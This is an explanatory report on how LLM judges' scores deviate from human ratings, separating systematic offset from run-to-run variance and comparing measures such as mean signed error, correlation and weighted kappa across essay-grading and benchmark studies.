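# Over-confident and under-confident scores from LLM judges, and whether analysis before scoring reduces variance

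## What an LLM judge's score is and the two ways it errs

In this report, an LLM judge is a large language model asked to grade a piece of text with a number. The text may be a school essay, an exam answer, a scientific paper under review, a search result or another model's reply. People use LLM judges because human grading is slow and expensive. But some judges consistently score higher than human raters, some score lower, and many give a different number when they grade the same text twice. People often advise having the judge write an analysis before it gives the number, but whether that helps depends on which of these errors one wants to reduce.

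### One grading call

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, collected more than 100,000 grading calls from twelve models, and these calls illustrate the usual procedure well. The main experiment used 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each call gave a model one essay and a rubric, the written criteria for grading. The ENEM rubric has five dimensions, which are qualities graded separately (grammar and coherence would be typical ones). Each dimension receives a score from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, so the total runs from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli asked for the scores in JSON, a format that programs can read, and capped the reply at 100 tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

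The model produces its reply one token at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and appends it to the text so far. It picks the score on the first dimension this way, from a handful of plausible numbers, and that score is part of the input when the model scores the second dimension. A program then reads the scores out of the reply. Sometimes a model returned a number that was not on the scale, such as 100. Sunkavalli's program changed it to the nearest allowed value, or to the lower of two equally near values, so a 100 became an 80.

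This procedure does not require the model to give reasons. *Same Judgement, Different Scores*, a 2026 study of scoring scales, mostly used a score-only prompt, which calls for only a single number within a stated range. Other prompts also call for reasons after the number or an analysis before it.

Many commercial services return the judge's written reply but hide the probabilities behind it. A judge is called black-box when the user sees only its text. The user can't see, for example, that a 7 only narrowly beat an 8, and has to repeat the call to find out whether the score changes. The service Sunkavalli used also didn't offer a random seed, a setting that lets a user replay the same random draw.

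### Why the same call can return different numbers

A model usually picks each token partly by chance. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes this as a weighted random choice, with a setting called temperature controlling the weights. The model gives each candidate token a raw value *z*. The token's probability is exp(*z*/*T*) divided by the sum of the same expression over all candidates, where *T* is the temperature. Raising the temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Lowering it shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and at temperature 0 the system takes the most likely one.

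Suppose that at temperature 1 a judge has a 20% chance of writing 6, a 50% chance of writing 7 and a 30% chance of writing 8. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so the chance of a 7 rises to 66% and the chance of a 6 falls to 11%. At temperature 0 the judge always writes 7. This removes the spread but barely changes the average, which goes from 7.1 to 7.0.

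Measurements on real judges follow this pattern. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a test in which a judge scored each of 30 replies five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0, but the judge ranked the replies about equally well at all three. In Sunkavalli's data, sampling temperature accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated calls, depending on the judge. Yet none of the eleven judges' average scores moved by more than 9 points in 1,000 between temperature 0 and temperature 0.7.

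Temperature matters less in some grading tasks. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked 1,151 structured physics answers without a model solution. Its average error, as a fraction of the available marks, stayed between 0.185 and 0.197 at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. An average over that many answers can stay level even when individual marks change.

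On hosted services, an LLM judge is often not perfectly repeatable, even at temperature 0. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round when they add numbers, so the order of addition can slightly change the result. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds. The number of other people using the service can therefore slightly change the token probabilities, which is enough to change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied. The laboratory sent one question to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With software that fixes the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical.

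*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) lists LLM judging among the practices in which people wrongly assume that results are repeatable. The problem may be worse for judges that reason at length, since a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The remaining variation can still be small. In *Instability Floors* (2026), an audit of clinical AI agents, measured instability fell to exactly zero at temperature 0 for three of four locally run models. The auditors could not set the temperature for two hosted models.

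### Offset and random error

A simple model covers both kinds of error:

judge score = human reference + systematic offset + random error

The human reference is the score a human rater gave the text, or the average of several raters' scores. The offset is the amount by which the judge generally scores too high or too low, and its direction stays the same. The random error averages to zero. Mouzouni (2026), in *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, similarly models a judge's output as the truth plus a bias plus zero-mean noise, and points out that calling the judge more times does not reduce the bias.

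Two hypothetical judges illustrate how the terms differ. Each grades the same essay six times on a ten-point scale, and the human reference score is 6.

| | Six scores | Average | Offset | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | +1 | 0 |
| Judge B | 8, 5, 6, 7, 4, 6 | 6 | 0 | 1.3 |

Both judges have a mean absolute error of one point, so that measure cannot tell them apart. Subtracting a point from every score would correct Judge A but give Judge B an offset it did not have. Averaging the six runs corrects Judge B but leaves Judge A's offset unchanged. A judge can have either error or both. For example, adding a point to each of Judge B's scores would give it the same offset as Judge A without changing its spread. Mean squared error includes both errors, since it equals the square of the offset plus the variance (1 + 0 for Judge A, 0 + 1.67 for Judge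 B).

Real judges differ in the same two ways, though less clearly. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, 2026) compared five judges with native-speaker experts. Grok 4.3 scored only 2.0 percentage points too high on average, but its typical distance from the expert, in either direction, was 13.0 points, the largest of the five. Claude Opus 4.7 had a larger average offset, 6.1 points, but a smaller typical distance, 11.4 points. (Grok graded fewer answers because no judge graded models from its own company.) Claude Sonnet 4.6 is closer to Judge A, except that it scores too low instead of too high. In Sunkavalli's study, its repeated scores agreed well enough for a single call to meet the usual standard of reliability, but they were 189 points out of 1,000 below the human reference.

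"Random error" in the equation covers both a judge's quirks about particular texts and its run-to-run variance, the spread of scores when the same judge grades the same text again with the same prompt. Grok's swings cannot come from sampling temperature, which the researchers had set to 0. They are disagreements with the experts about particular answers, and a judge may repeat such a disagreement every time it grades the answer. Sunkavalli ran every call at least three times and so could separate the two kinds of error. Differences in the judges' general severity made up 16.7% of the variance in ENEM scores, quirks about particular essays 14.3%, and differences between repeated calls only 7.8%.

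The offset depends on the whole call, including the prompt, and not only on the model. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) began after researchers added one example of a four-point answer to the prompt of a judge for financial advice and unintentionally shifted the scores of unrelated answers.

### Two meanings of "over-confident"

Here, an LLM judge's scores are over-confident if they are higher than the human reference on average, and under-confident if they are lower, on a scale where higher means better. Much of the literature instead calls a judge over-confident when its certainty in its verdicts exceeds the share of them that are right.

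Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, use the word in this second sense and measure certainty in three ways. They asked the judge to state its confidence along with its verdict. They asked it the same question ten times at temperature 0.7 and counted how often the most common verdict came back. They also read the probability of the verdict token, which is unavailable for a black-box judge. They compared certainty with correctness using the expected calibration error, which groups verdicts by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps. "Calibration" in that literature means matching confidence to accuracy, whereas for scores it means adjusting them with a sample of texts that humans have also graded.

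LLM judges are usually highly confident. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026), seven models decided whether student answers met a rubric item. 86% of the confidence values, either stated by the models or implied by their token probabilities, were above 0.8, while average accuracy was about 70% to 78%.

Such certainty does not show whether a score is too high or too low. In *PRAIB*, Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026) had models review conference papers and give both a rating and a confidence score, as human reviewers do. With the more detailed of two prompts, DeepSeek-V3 gave its confidence as 4 out of 5 in 99% of reviews, but its ratings clustered at 8 out of 10, with a second cluster at 2. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that four small models rated search results too high on average. On yes-or-no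 judgments, the models put over 95% probability on their answers whether these were right or wrong, including when they rejected a passage that human assessors found relevant.

Llama 3.3 70B can be over-certain and still score too low. On Tian and colleagues' test, which requires picking the better of two answers, it was right 42% of the time, with a calibration error of 47 percentage points. When Sunkavalli had the same model grade English school essays, its scores were lower than the trained raters' by an average of 19% of the scale. Someone who knew only that Llama is an "overconfident judge" might have lowered these scores further. The tasks are different, and on the Portuguese essays the model scored 30 points in 1,000 too high, which is one more reason not to infer from a judge's certainty whether its scores are too high or too low.

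### What each error spoils

An offset causes errors wherever the level of a score matters, as it does with a pass mark. Amazon's Nova Lite scored the ENEM essays 148 points too low on average. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays passed under the human reference but failed under the judge. Random error also moves essays across the pass mark, but in both directions, so its effects on the pass rate partly cancel.

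Claims about a system's absolute quality suffer in the same way. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. If half of a system's answers are right, the judge will accept 60% of them all (45% that are right and 15% that are wrong). A larger sample will make that figure look more precise without correcting it.

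Subtracting one text's score from another's removes a constant offset, which shifts both scores equally, but leaves random error. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score pairs of answers 50 times and found a standard deviation of about 0.60 points between runs, so a single score has a margin of about ±1.2 points. The average gap between competing answers was only 0.19 to 0.36 points. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 0.85 points. If the noise is roughly normal, scoring each answer once will put two answers that truly differ by 0.36 points in the wrong order about one time in three.

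### The human reference is noisy too

Human raters also disagree. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) includes a machine-learning exam on which two people graded each of 1,038 students. The typical error between human graders was 5.13 points on a scale of about 65. Reviewers of scientific papers agree much less. Żurawicki and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and got 0.34 for one leading machine-learning conference and 0.24 for another.

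Over many texts, random human error averages out of the offset, though it still makes the judge look more erratic than it is. Leniency shared by the raters remains, so if they are half a point too generous, a fair judge will appear half a point too severe. Abdoli and colleagues faced this problem because their Egyptian experts graded more leniently than their Iraqi ones, and only one expert had graded each answer.

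LLM judges can differ in their offsets far more than trained human raters do. In four sets of English essays that Sunkavalli studied, two trained raters scored each essay, and their average scores never differed by more than 1% of the scale in any set. The gap between the most lenient and the most severe of the eleven LLM judges ranged from 15% to 33% of the scale across the sets.

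## How the mean signed error is measured on each dimension

To estimate a judge's offset, an evaluator takes texts that humans have already scored, has the judge score them too, and averages the differences. For one scoring dimension and *n* texts,

mean signed error = Σ (judge score − human reference) / *n*

where Σ stands for the sum over all *n* texts. A positive result means that the scores on this dimension are over-confident, and a negative one that they are under-confident. The result is in the units of the scale, so +0.6 on a five-point scale is six tenths of a point. Papers also call this quantity signed bias or signed mean error.

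### A worked example

Suppose that humans and a judge score the same five texts from 1 to 5, once for clarity and once for accuracy.

| Text | Clarity: human | Clarity: judge | Difference | Accuracy: human | Accuracy: judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | +1 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | +1 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
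| Mean | 3.4 | 4.0 | **+0.6** | 3.6 | 3.2 | **−0.4** |

The clarity differences add up to +3, which gives an offset of +0.6. The accuracy differences add up to −2, which gives −0.4. Pooling all ten differences gives +0.1, which makes the judge look almost unbiased. Subtracting 0.1 from every score would leave clarity half a point too high on average and make accuracy slightly worse, at half a point too low.

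Averaging the two dimensions into one overall score hides even more of the judge's error. The human average is 3.5 for every text, and the judge's average is also 3.5 for four of the five. But on three of those four texts, the judge scored clarity a point too high and accuracy a point too low. A writer who relied on the judge's separate scores would conclude that the text was more clear than accurate, when the human raters thought the reverse.

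### The confidence interval

Five texts are a small sample, and a different five might have given different offsets. The usual way to express this uncertainty is the bootstrap. A program draws *n* texts at random from the sample, allowing repeats, and recalculates the offset. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For the example, one can work out the ranges exactly: +0.2 to +1.0 for clarity and −1.0 to +0.4 for accuracy. So these texts suggest that the judge inflates clarity, but they can't settle whether it deflates accuracy. (With so few texts, bootstrap intervals also tend to be too narrow.)

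The program should draw whole texts, and each time it draws one, it should include all the scores for that text, including those from repeated runs and any other dimensions in the average. Drawing single scores would treat them as independent, which they are not, because an odd text is likely to mislead the judge in every run.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models and nine people score 300 replies from 0 to 100. Each model scored every reply three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score each time for 97.3% of the replies, so its 900 scores hold hardly more information than 300 would. Treating them as independent would make the confidence interval too narrow by a factor of about 1.7. Tiwari averaged the three scores for each reply and resampled whole replies 5,000 times. The mean signed error was +23.0 points for LLaMA and +9.5 for Qwen2.5-7B.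 The nine people agreed closely with one another, so noise in their scores explains little of this error. Resampling whole questions would be stricter, because the 300 replies answered only 100 questions and a confusing question may affect all three of its replies.

### What other agreement statistics miss

Studies of LLM judges more often report other statistics, such as the mean absolute error, which drops the minus signs before averaging. It gives the average distance between the judge's and the human's scores, 0.6 points for clarity and 0.8 for accuracy in the example, but not whether the judge scored higher or lower than the human.

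Correlation measures something else. Pearson's *r*, which *Judge's Verdict* (2025) uses as a first test for judges, is

*r* = Σ (*J* − mean *J*)(*H* − mean *H*) / √[Σ (*J* − mean *J*)² × Σ (*H* − mean *H*)²]

where *J* is the judge's score and *H* the human one. Each score enters only as a distance from its own rater's mean. If the judge adds two points to every score, its mean also rises by two points, every distance stays the same, and so does *r*. Rank correlations such as Spearman's cannot detect the change either, since the order of the texts is the same. No correlation, however high, can therefore rule out an offset.

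Cohen's kappa, the second test in *Judge's Verdict*, compares exact agreement with chance. It equals (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the share of texts on which the two raters agree and *P*ₑ is the share one would expect by chance. For ordered scores, researchers often prefer quadratic-weighted kappa, which penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size. It can be written as

weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared difference) / (variance of *J* + variance of *H* + offset²)

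The denominator is the mean squared difference expected if the two raters' scores were paired at random. On clarity, kappa is 1 − 0.6 / (0.40 + 1.04 + 0.36), or 0.67. An offset lowers this kappa because its square is added to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, which moves the fraction closer to one. But squaring removes the offset's sign, so kappa can't be used to tell whether the judge scores too high or too low. Random error also lowers kappa, so a low value could come from either kind of error.

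The next table compares the four statistics on the worked example and on two imaginary judges. One judge adds one point to each human clarity score (on a scale long enough to allow it), and the other subtracts one point.

| | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | +0.6 | 0.6 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
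| Human score plus 1 | +1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Human score minus 1 | −1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

Only the mean signed error distinguishes the two imaginary judges. Both correlate perfectly with the humans, although neither gives a single correct score.

Real scores can also correlate strongly yet differ on average. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) compared several judges. DeepSeek v3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest correlation of the pairs it reports, 0.895 over 595 items, but DeepSeek's scores were 0.122 lower on average, which is more than the standard deviation of the differences. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek v3.2 had a lower correlation, 0.820, but their average scores were only 0.004 apart. In Sunkavalli's essay study, a correlation of 0.52 or a weighted kappa of 0.30 did not show whether a judge was 30 points above the human scale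 or 190 below it.

Correlation is reasonable when only the ranking matters. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) collected 13 studies that correlated judges with medical experts. The correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. According to the review, such figures should be interpreted separately from agreement on the labels.

But an offset can distort even a ranking if it differs between the groups being compared. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had people complete three tasks with the help of a GPT or Claude model and used GPT-5 to score the results from 1 to 5. To check the judge, three human raters scored 54 submissions per task. The judge's scores correlated weakly with the raters' average on two of the tasks (0.17 and 0.16), but the raters' scores also correlated weakly with one another, and the researchers considered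 the judge about as consistent with people as people were with each other. The judge's scores were too high by 0.33 points for work done with GPT models and by 0.15 points for work done with Claude models. The 0.18-point difference between these offsets could be chance (*p* = 0.07), but it is slightly larger than the 0.15-point advantage that the judge gave GPT-assisted work across the full study.

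### Why signed and absolute error belong together

Errors in opposite directions cancel in the mean signed error, so Abdoli and colleagues also reported the mean absolute error in their study of Arabic. Expert native speakers wrote 103 questions about Egyptian and Iraqi culture and language, and they graded 302 answers from three models. Each rubric lists points that a good answer earns and penalties for errors that the expert found in that particular answer. The score is the net total as a percentage of the points available, and it can be negative.

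One question was about Iraqis' nicknames for the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes, which come from the notes' colors. Meta's Muse Spark earned none of the 37 available points and lost 26 for errors, which gave it a score of −70%. It lost four of those points for making up a nickname for the 50,000 dinar note. A judge that missed only that error would have scored the answer 11 percentage points too high.

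The absolute and signed errors can be used to calculate how much a judge over-scores and under-scores. The absolute error is the average over-scoring plus the average under-scoring, and the signed error is the first minus the second. Half the sum of the two errors is therefore the over-scoring, and half their difference is the under-scoring. The last two columns below give these values, calculated from the published figures, in percentage points.

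| Judge | Mean signed error | Mean absolute error | Over-scoring | Under-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1.1 | 10.2 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.3 | 10.6 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +6.1 | 11.4 | 8.7 | 2.6 |
| Qwen Plus | +6.6 | 12.4 | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | +2.0 | 13.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |

Four of the five judges were lenient. Grok's offset is the smallest of the four only because its large errors in both directions nearly cancel. Difficult material does not explain those errors, because Grok did not grade its own answers, which were the hardest for the other judges to grade. GPT-5.4's small offset also depends on cancellation, though its errors were smaller than Grok's. Claude Opus 4.7 erred mostly in one direction, as did LLaMA in Tiwari's study, where the same calculation gives 25.4 points of over-scoring and 2.3 of under-scoring.

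Part of the leniency may come from the design of the rubrics. The penalties cover only errors that the expert had already found, so the only mistake a judge can make on these items is to miss a penalty, which raises the score. GPT-5.4 was still slightly severe overall, so it must have withheld credit that the experts gave.

### Offsets across nine sets of texts

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, measured offsets on a wider range of material. They took nine panels, or samples of human-graded texts, from seven public benchmarks. The texts include essays by learners of English, chatbot conversations, chemistry answers and replies to health questions. The panels contain 5,003 pairs of one text and one criterion. On two panels, each criterion is either met or not met. The other seven are ordinal, meaning that most of their criteria have three to five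 ordered levels.

Five judges graded every pair. Three were LLMs from the vendors' cheaper ranges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The other two were "decision models", Jev from TypeSafe and the Decider from Perplexity. A decision model works like a classifier, returning a probability for each permitted answer and writing no text. All five judges read the same criteria, and the researchers compared their answers with the average human rating, rounded to the nearest level. The offsets on the ordinal panels, in levels, were as follows:

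| Panel | Levels | Jev | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek | Decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner essays (ELLIPSE) | 5 | −1.25 | −1.28 | −0.77 | −1.16 | −0.46 |
| Single chatbot turns (FED-Turn) | 3 | −0.37 | −0.23 | −0.15 | −0.18 | −0.49 |
| Whole chatbot dialogues (FED-Dialogue) | 3 | −0.56 | −0.55 | −0.35 | −0.52 | −0.64 |
| Assistant replies (HelpSteer2) | 5 | −0.33 | −0.48 | −0.26 | −0.39 | +0.09 |
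| Long answers to lay questions (LFQA) | 3–4 | −0.18 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Replies using a given fact (USR Topical-Chat) | 3 | 0.00 | +0.12 | 0.00 | +0.16 | +0.09 |
| Replies using a given persona (USR PersonaChat) | 3 | −0.36 | −0.27 | −0.39 | −0.33 | −0.39 |

On six of the seven panels, Jev and every LLM judge scored below the human raters. The number stayed at six when the LLM judges read a whole rubric at once, when more expensive models replaced them, and when they ran at high reasoning effort. The judges read the researchers' versions of the rubrics, while the raters followed each benchmark's own instructions, so rating conventions missing from the rubrics may explain some of the gap.

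The Decider is the exception. It scored below the raters on four panels and slightly above them on three. On the assistant replies, for example, the 95% interval for its offset runs from +0.003 to +0.167 levels. That panel is not a fully independent test, because the Decider's training data included human labels from the same benchmark. The intervals may also be a little too narrow, because they come from resampling whole texts, and on this panel and three others several texts share a prompt or a conversation. When Rao and Callison-Burch resampled by prompt or conversation to compare Jev's accuracy with that of the LLM judges, nine of twelve intervals became wider.

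On the two panels with yes-or-no criteria, the LLM judges did not all err in the same direction, and a judge's error on one panel did not predict its error on the other. Luna marked health criteria as met 13.8 percentage points less often than physicians did, but marked chemistry criteria as met 2.2 points more often than the teaching assistants did. Gemini marked chemistry criteria as met 6.8 points less often than the teaching assistants did, but its rate on health criteria was almost the same as the physicians'.

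A panel's overall offset also combines offsets that differ widely between dimensions. The learner essays are scored on six dimensions, and Jev's offset ranged from −0.62 levels on cohesion to −1.77 on grammar. Luna's range was wider, from −0.52 to −1.95 on the same two dimensions. Adding 1.25 levels to all of Jev's scores would make its cohesion scores too high and leave its grammar scores half a level too low. On the assistant replies, the Decider's offset of +0.09 comes almost entirely from correctness, which it scored 0.41 levels too high.

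Errors on different dimensions can also cancel in practice, as they did in the worked example. On the yes-or-no criteria in the dialogue panels, Jev gave a pass 74.2% of the time and the humans did so 74.7% of the time. But on the Topical-Chat replies, Jev wrongly passed 17 as understandable and wrongly failed 16 on whether they used the supplied fact.

The essays also show clearly that a correlation can miss an offset. Averaged over the six dimensions, Jev's rank correlation with the raters' mean was 0.481, and the two human raters' correlation with each other was 0.483, so Jev ranked the essays about as well as a trained rater. (The comparison slightly favors Jev, since an average of two ratings is less noisy than one.) But Jev chose the same level as the human label only 13.4% of the time, and 99.5% of its errors were underestimates. Its mean absolute error of 1.26 levels was therefore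 almost the same size as its offset. Moving every score up one level raised the exact matches to 50.4% and the weighted kappa from 0.15 to 0.34.

### How the human reference can set the sign

Jev's offset on the essays is large enough to remain under any reasonable choice of reference, but the Decider's is not. Two trained raters scored each essay, and their average fell halfway between two levels on 725 of the 1,548 essay-criterion pairs. Suppose one rater gives a 3 and the other a 4, and the judge answers 3. If the evaluator rounds the average of 3.5 up, the judge is a full level too low. If the evaluator rounds it down, the judge is right, and if the average stays at 3.5, the judge is half a level too low.

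Rao and Callison-Burch rounded halfway labels up, which raised the average label by 0.23 levels. Rounding them down instead lowers each halfway label by a full level and so raises every judge's offset by about 0.47 levels.

| Judge | Halves rounded up | Unrounded average | Halves rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | −1.28 | −1.04 | −0.81 |
| Jev | −1.25 | −1.01 | −0.78 |
| DeepSeek | −1.16 | −0.93 | −0.69 |
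| Gemini | −0.77 | −0.54 | −0.30 |
| Decider | −0.46 | −0.23 | +0.004 |

The same answers from the Decider are nearly half a level too severe under one rounding rule and have essentially no offset under the other. The unrounded average is the better reference for measuring an offset because it doesn't shift the labels up or down. Rounded labels are necessary only for statistics that require matching levels, such as exact accuracy.

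Missing ratings raise a similar problem. One criterion for the chatbot dialogues is whether the system recovers from its own errors. Raters answered "not applicable" in 29 of 125 ratings, usually because they had seen no error. The label averages only the numerical ratings, which probably came mostly from people who saw an error. Jev could also decline to answer, but it rated eight of the dialogues and chose the lowest level every time. The human labels for those eight were all at the middle or top level. If a chatbot made no errors, "no" is a defensible answer to whether it recovered from them, but it is counted here as severity.

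The choice of raters may matter more than these details. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used a set of 1,600 summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had all rated. The same judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's scores did, which suggests that the two groups were measuring different things.

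Narayanan's figures are correlations, but the choice of panel can also change the sign of a judge's offset. If experts gave a set of summaries an average score of 3.2 and crowdworkers gave them 3.8, a judge that averaged 3.5 would be 0.3 points too generous by the experts' standard and 0.3 points too harsh by the crowdworkers'.

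## Which judges score too high and which too low

The choice of human raters can change a judge's offset, so a fair comparison requires every judge to grade the same texts and be checked against the same human scores. Sunkavalli did this with twelve models. Their average scores on Portuguese essays differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Only one judge scored the Portuguese essays too high, and it scored English essays far too low.

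### Twelve judges on the same essays

Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, writing down the hypotheses and the rules for testing them before collecting the data. The 2,377 essays were the 977 Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM and 1,400 English student essays, 350 from each of four sets in the public ASAP collection. The judges were six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta and one Qwen model. Each ran on Amazon's hosting service at temperature 0.7 and graded every essay three times. Including side experiments, the study took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

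The table gives each judge's offset. The English figures are averages over the four sets, expressed as a percentage of the score range because each set has its own scale.

| Judge | Portuguese: offset (points in 1,000) | Portuguese: correlation with human scores | English: offset (% of range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | −19.1 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | −11.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 | −21.1 |
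| Qwen3 32B | −55 | .49 | −16.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | −21.7 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | .51 | −16.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | .51 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | .55 | −17.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | .52 | −31.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | −17.8 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | −21.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | −18.4 |

On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge. Eleven of the twelve offsets met the pre-registered test for a substantial effect, and Nova 2 Lite's narrowly missed it. The 219-point gap between Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 hardly depends on which essays were sampled (its 95% interval is 212 to 226). The gap averages 44 points on each of the five dimensions, more than one 40-point step of the rubric.

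The correlations all lie between .47 and .56. Picking the judge with the highest correlation would have meant picking Claude Opus 4.6, one of the most severe judges, which scored the essays 147 points too low.

Because an offset lowers weighted kappa, Sunkavalli also tested whether severity distorts the choice of a judge by that measure. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's offsets on half of the essays, removed them from its scores on the other half and ranked the judges again. Some adjacent judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was .029, and chance alone could have produced one of up to .107. The test showed no sign that severity leads people to choose the wrong judge, though it could have missed small effects. Severity does become a problem when people use the chosen judge's scores without correcting them.

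The human scores for the Portuguese essays are a fairly weak reference. They come from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, and the collection has only one set of scores per essay and no information about the graders. Any leniency among those graders would shift every offset equally, so the differences between judges would stay the same. A shift of about 30 points in the human scores would reverse the sign of the offset for Llama 3.3 or Nova 2 Lite, while reversing it for Claude Sonnet 4.6 would take 189 points.

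### The same judges on English essays

The English essays have a better reference because two trained raters scored each one independently. All eleven judges scored below the raters' average on all four sets. The 44 offsets run from −1.1% of the score range (Qwen3 on the eighth ASAP set) to −42.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5 on the first).

The judges' order of severity also differed between the Portuguese and English essays. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe on the Portuguese essays but sixth of eleven on the English ones, where Haiku 4.5 was the most severe by a wide margin. Llama 3.3 was slightly lenient on the Portuguese essays but scored the English ones too low by 19% of the score range. A judge's offset could also vary widely within English: Llama 4 Maverick scored the seventh set too low by 39% of the range and the eighth, a collection of long narratives, too low by 8%.

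The judges' spread was 15% to 33% of the range, while the two trained raters differed by about 1%. This comparison is a little unfair to the judges, because the highest and lowest of eleven judges will usually be further apart than two raters are. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, and found that the figure for the judges' average scores was 8 to 15 times what the gap between the two raters would imply for trained humans.

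### New versions and reworded rubrics

The twelve judges include five pairs in which one model succeeds another from the same company. In all five, the newer model was either harsher or more lenient on the Portuguese essays than the older one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored the essays 45 points higher than Sonnet 4 did, and Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4.6 scored them 19 points lower than Opus 4.5. Nova 2 Lite scored them 125 points higher than Nova Lite, and Llama 4 Maverick scored them 71 points lower than Llama 3.3.

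To test whether chance could explain these shifts, Sunkavalli took the difference between the two versions' scores on each essay and randomly reversed the signs of these differences many times. If the versions were equally severe, the real shift would be similar to the shifts produced by these random reversals. Each of the five real shifts was larger than the largest shift across the pairs in 99% of the random trials.

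If a school switched judges from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two exam years, its scores would fall by 133 points even if its students wrote just as well as before. Adding 56 points to every score would have corrected Sonnet 4.5, but would still leave Sonnet 4.6's scores 133 points too low. The Sonnet models also show that the direction of one change does not predict the direction of the next.

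Weighted kappa clearly moved in four of the five pairs, contradicting Sunkavalli's expectation that an update would shift severity without changing agreement with humans. It fell from .36 to .25 between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, for example, and rose from .18 to .33 between the two Nova Lite models. Someone who monitors kappa may therefore notice that a judge has changed, but not whether it has become harsher or more lenient.

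Strictly speaking, these are differences between hosted services, because a new version may arrive with new serving software and a provider can change what runs behind a model's name. To check for changes during data collection, Sunkavalli had every judge grade the same twelve essays at temperature 0 at the start, partway through and at the end. The check revealed that the service had cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 before the English essays, which is why that judge has no English score.

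The rubric's wording can also affect how judges rank by severity. Sunkavalli reworded the rubric in each language without changing its meaning, then compared the order of eleven judges under the two versions using Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of judges that keep their order minus the share that swap. Tau was .89 in Portuguese, or 3 swaps among the 55 pairs. In English it was .56, or about 12 swaps, which is below the pre-registered standard of .8. The judges still differed widely under the reworded English rubric, by 26% of the range on the first set instead of 33%. The English results are therefore good evidence that judges differ in severity, but weaker evidence about which judge is the most severe.

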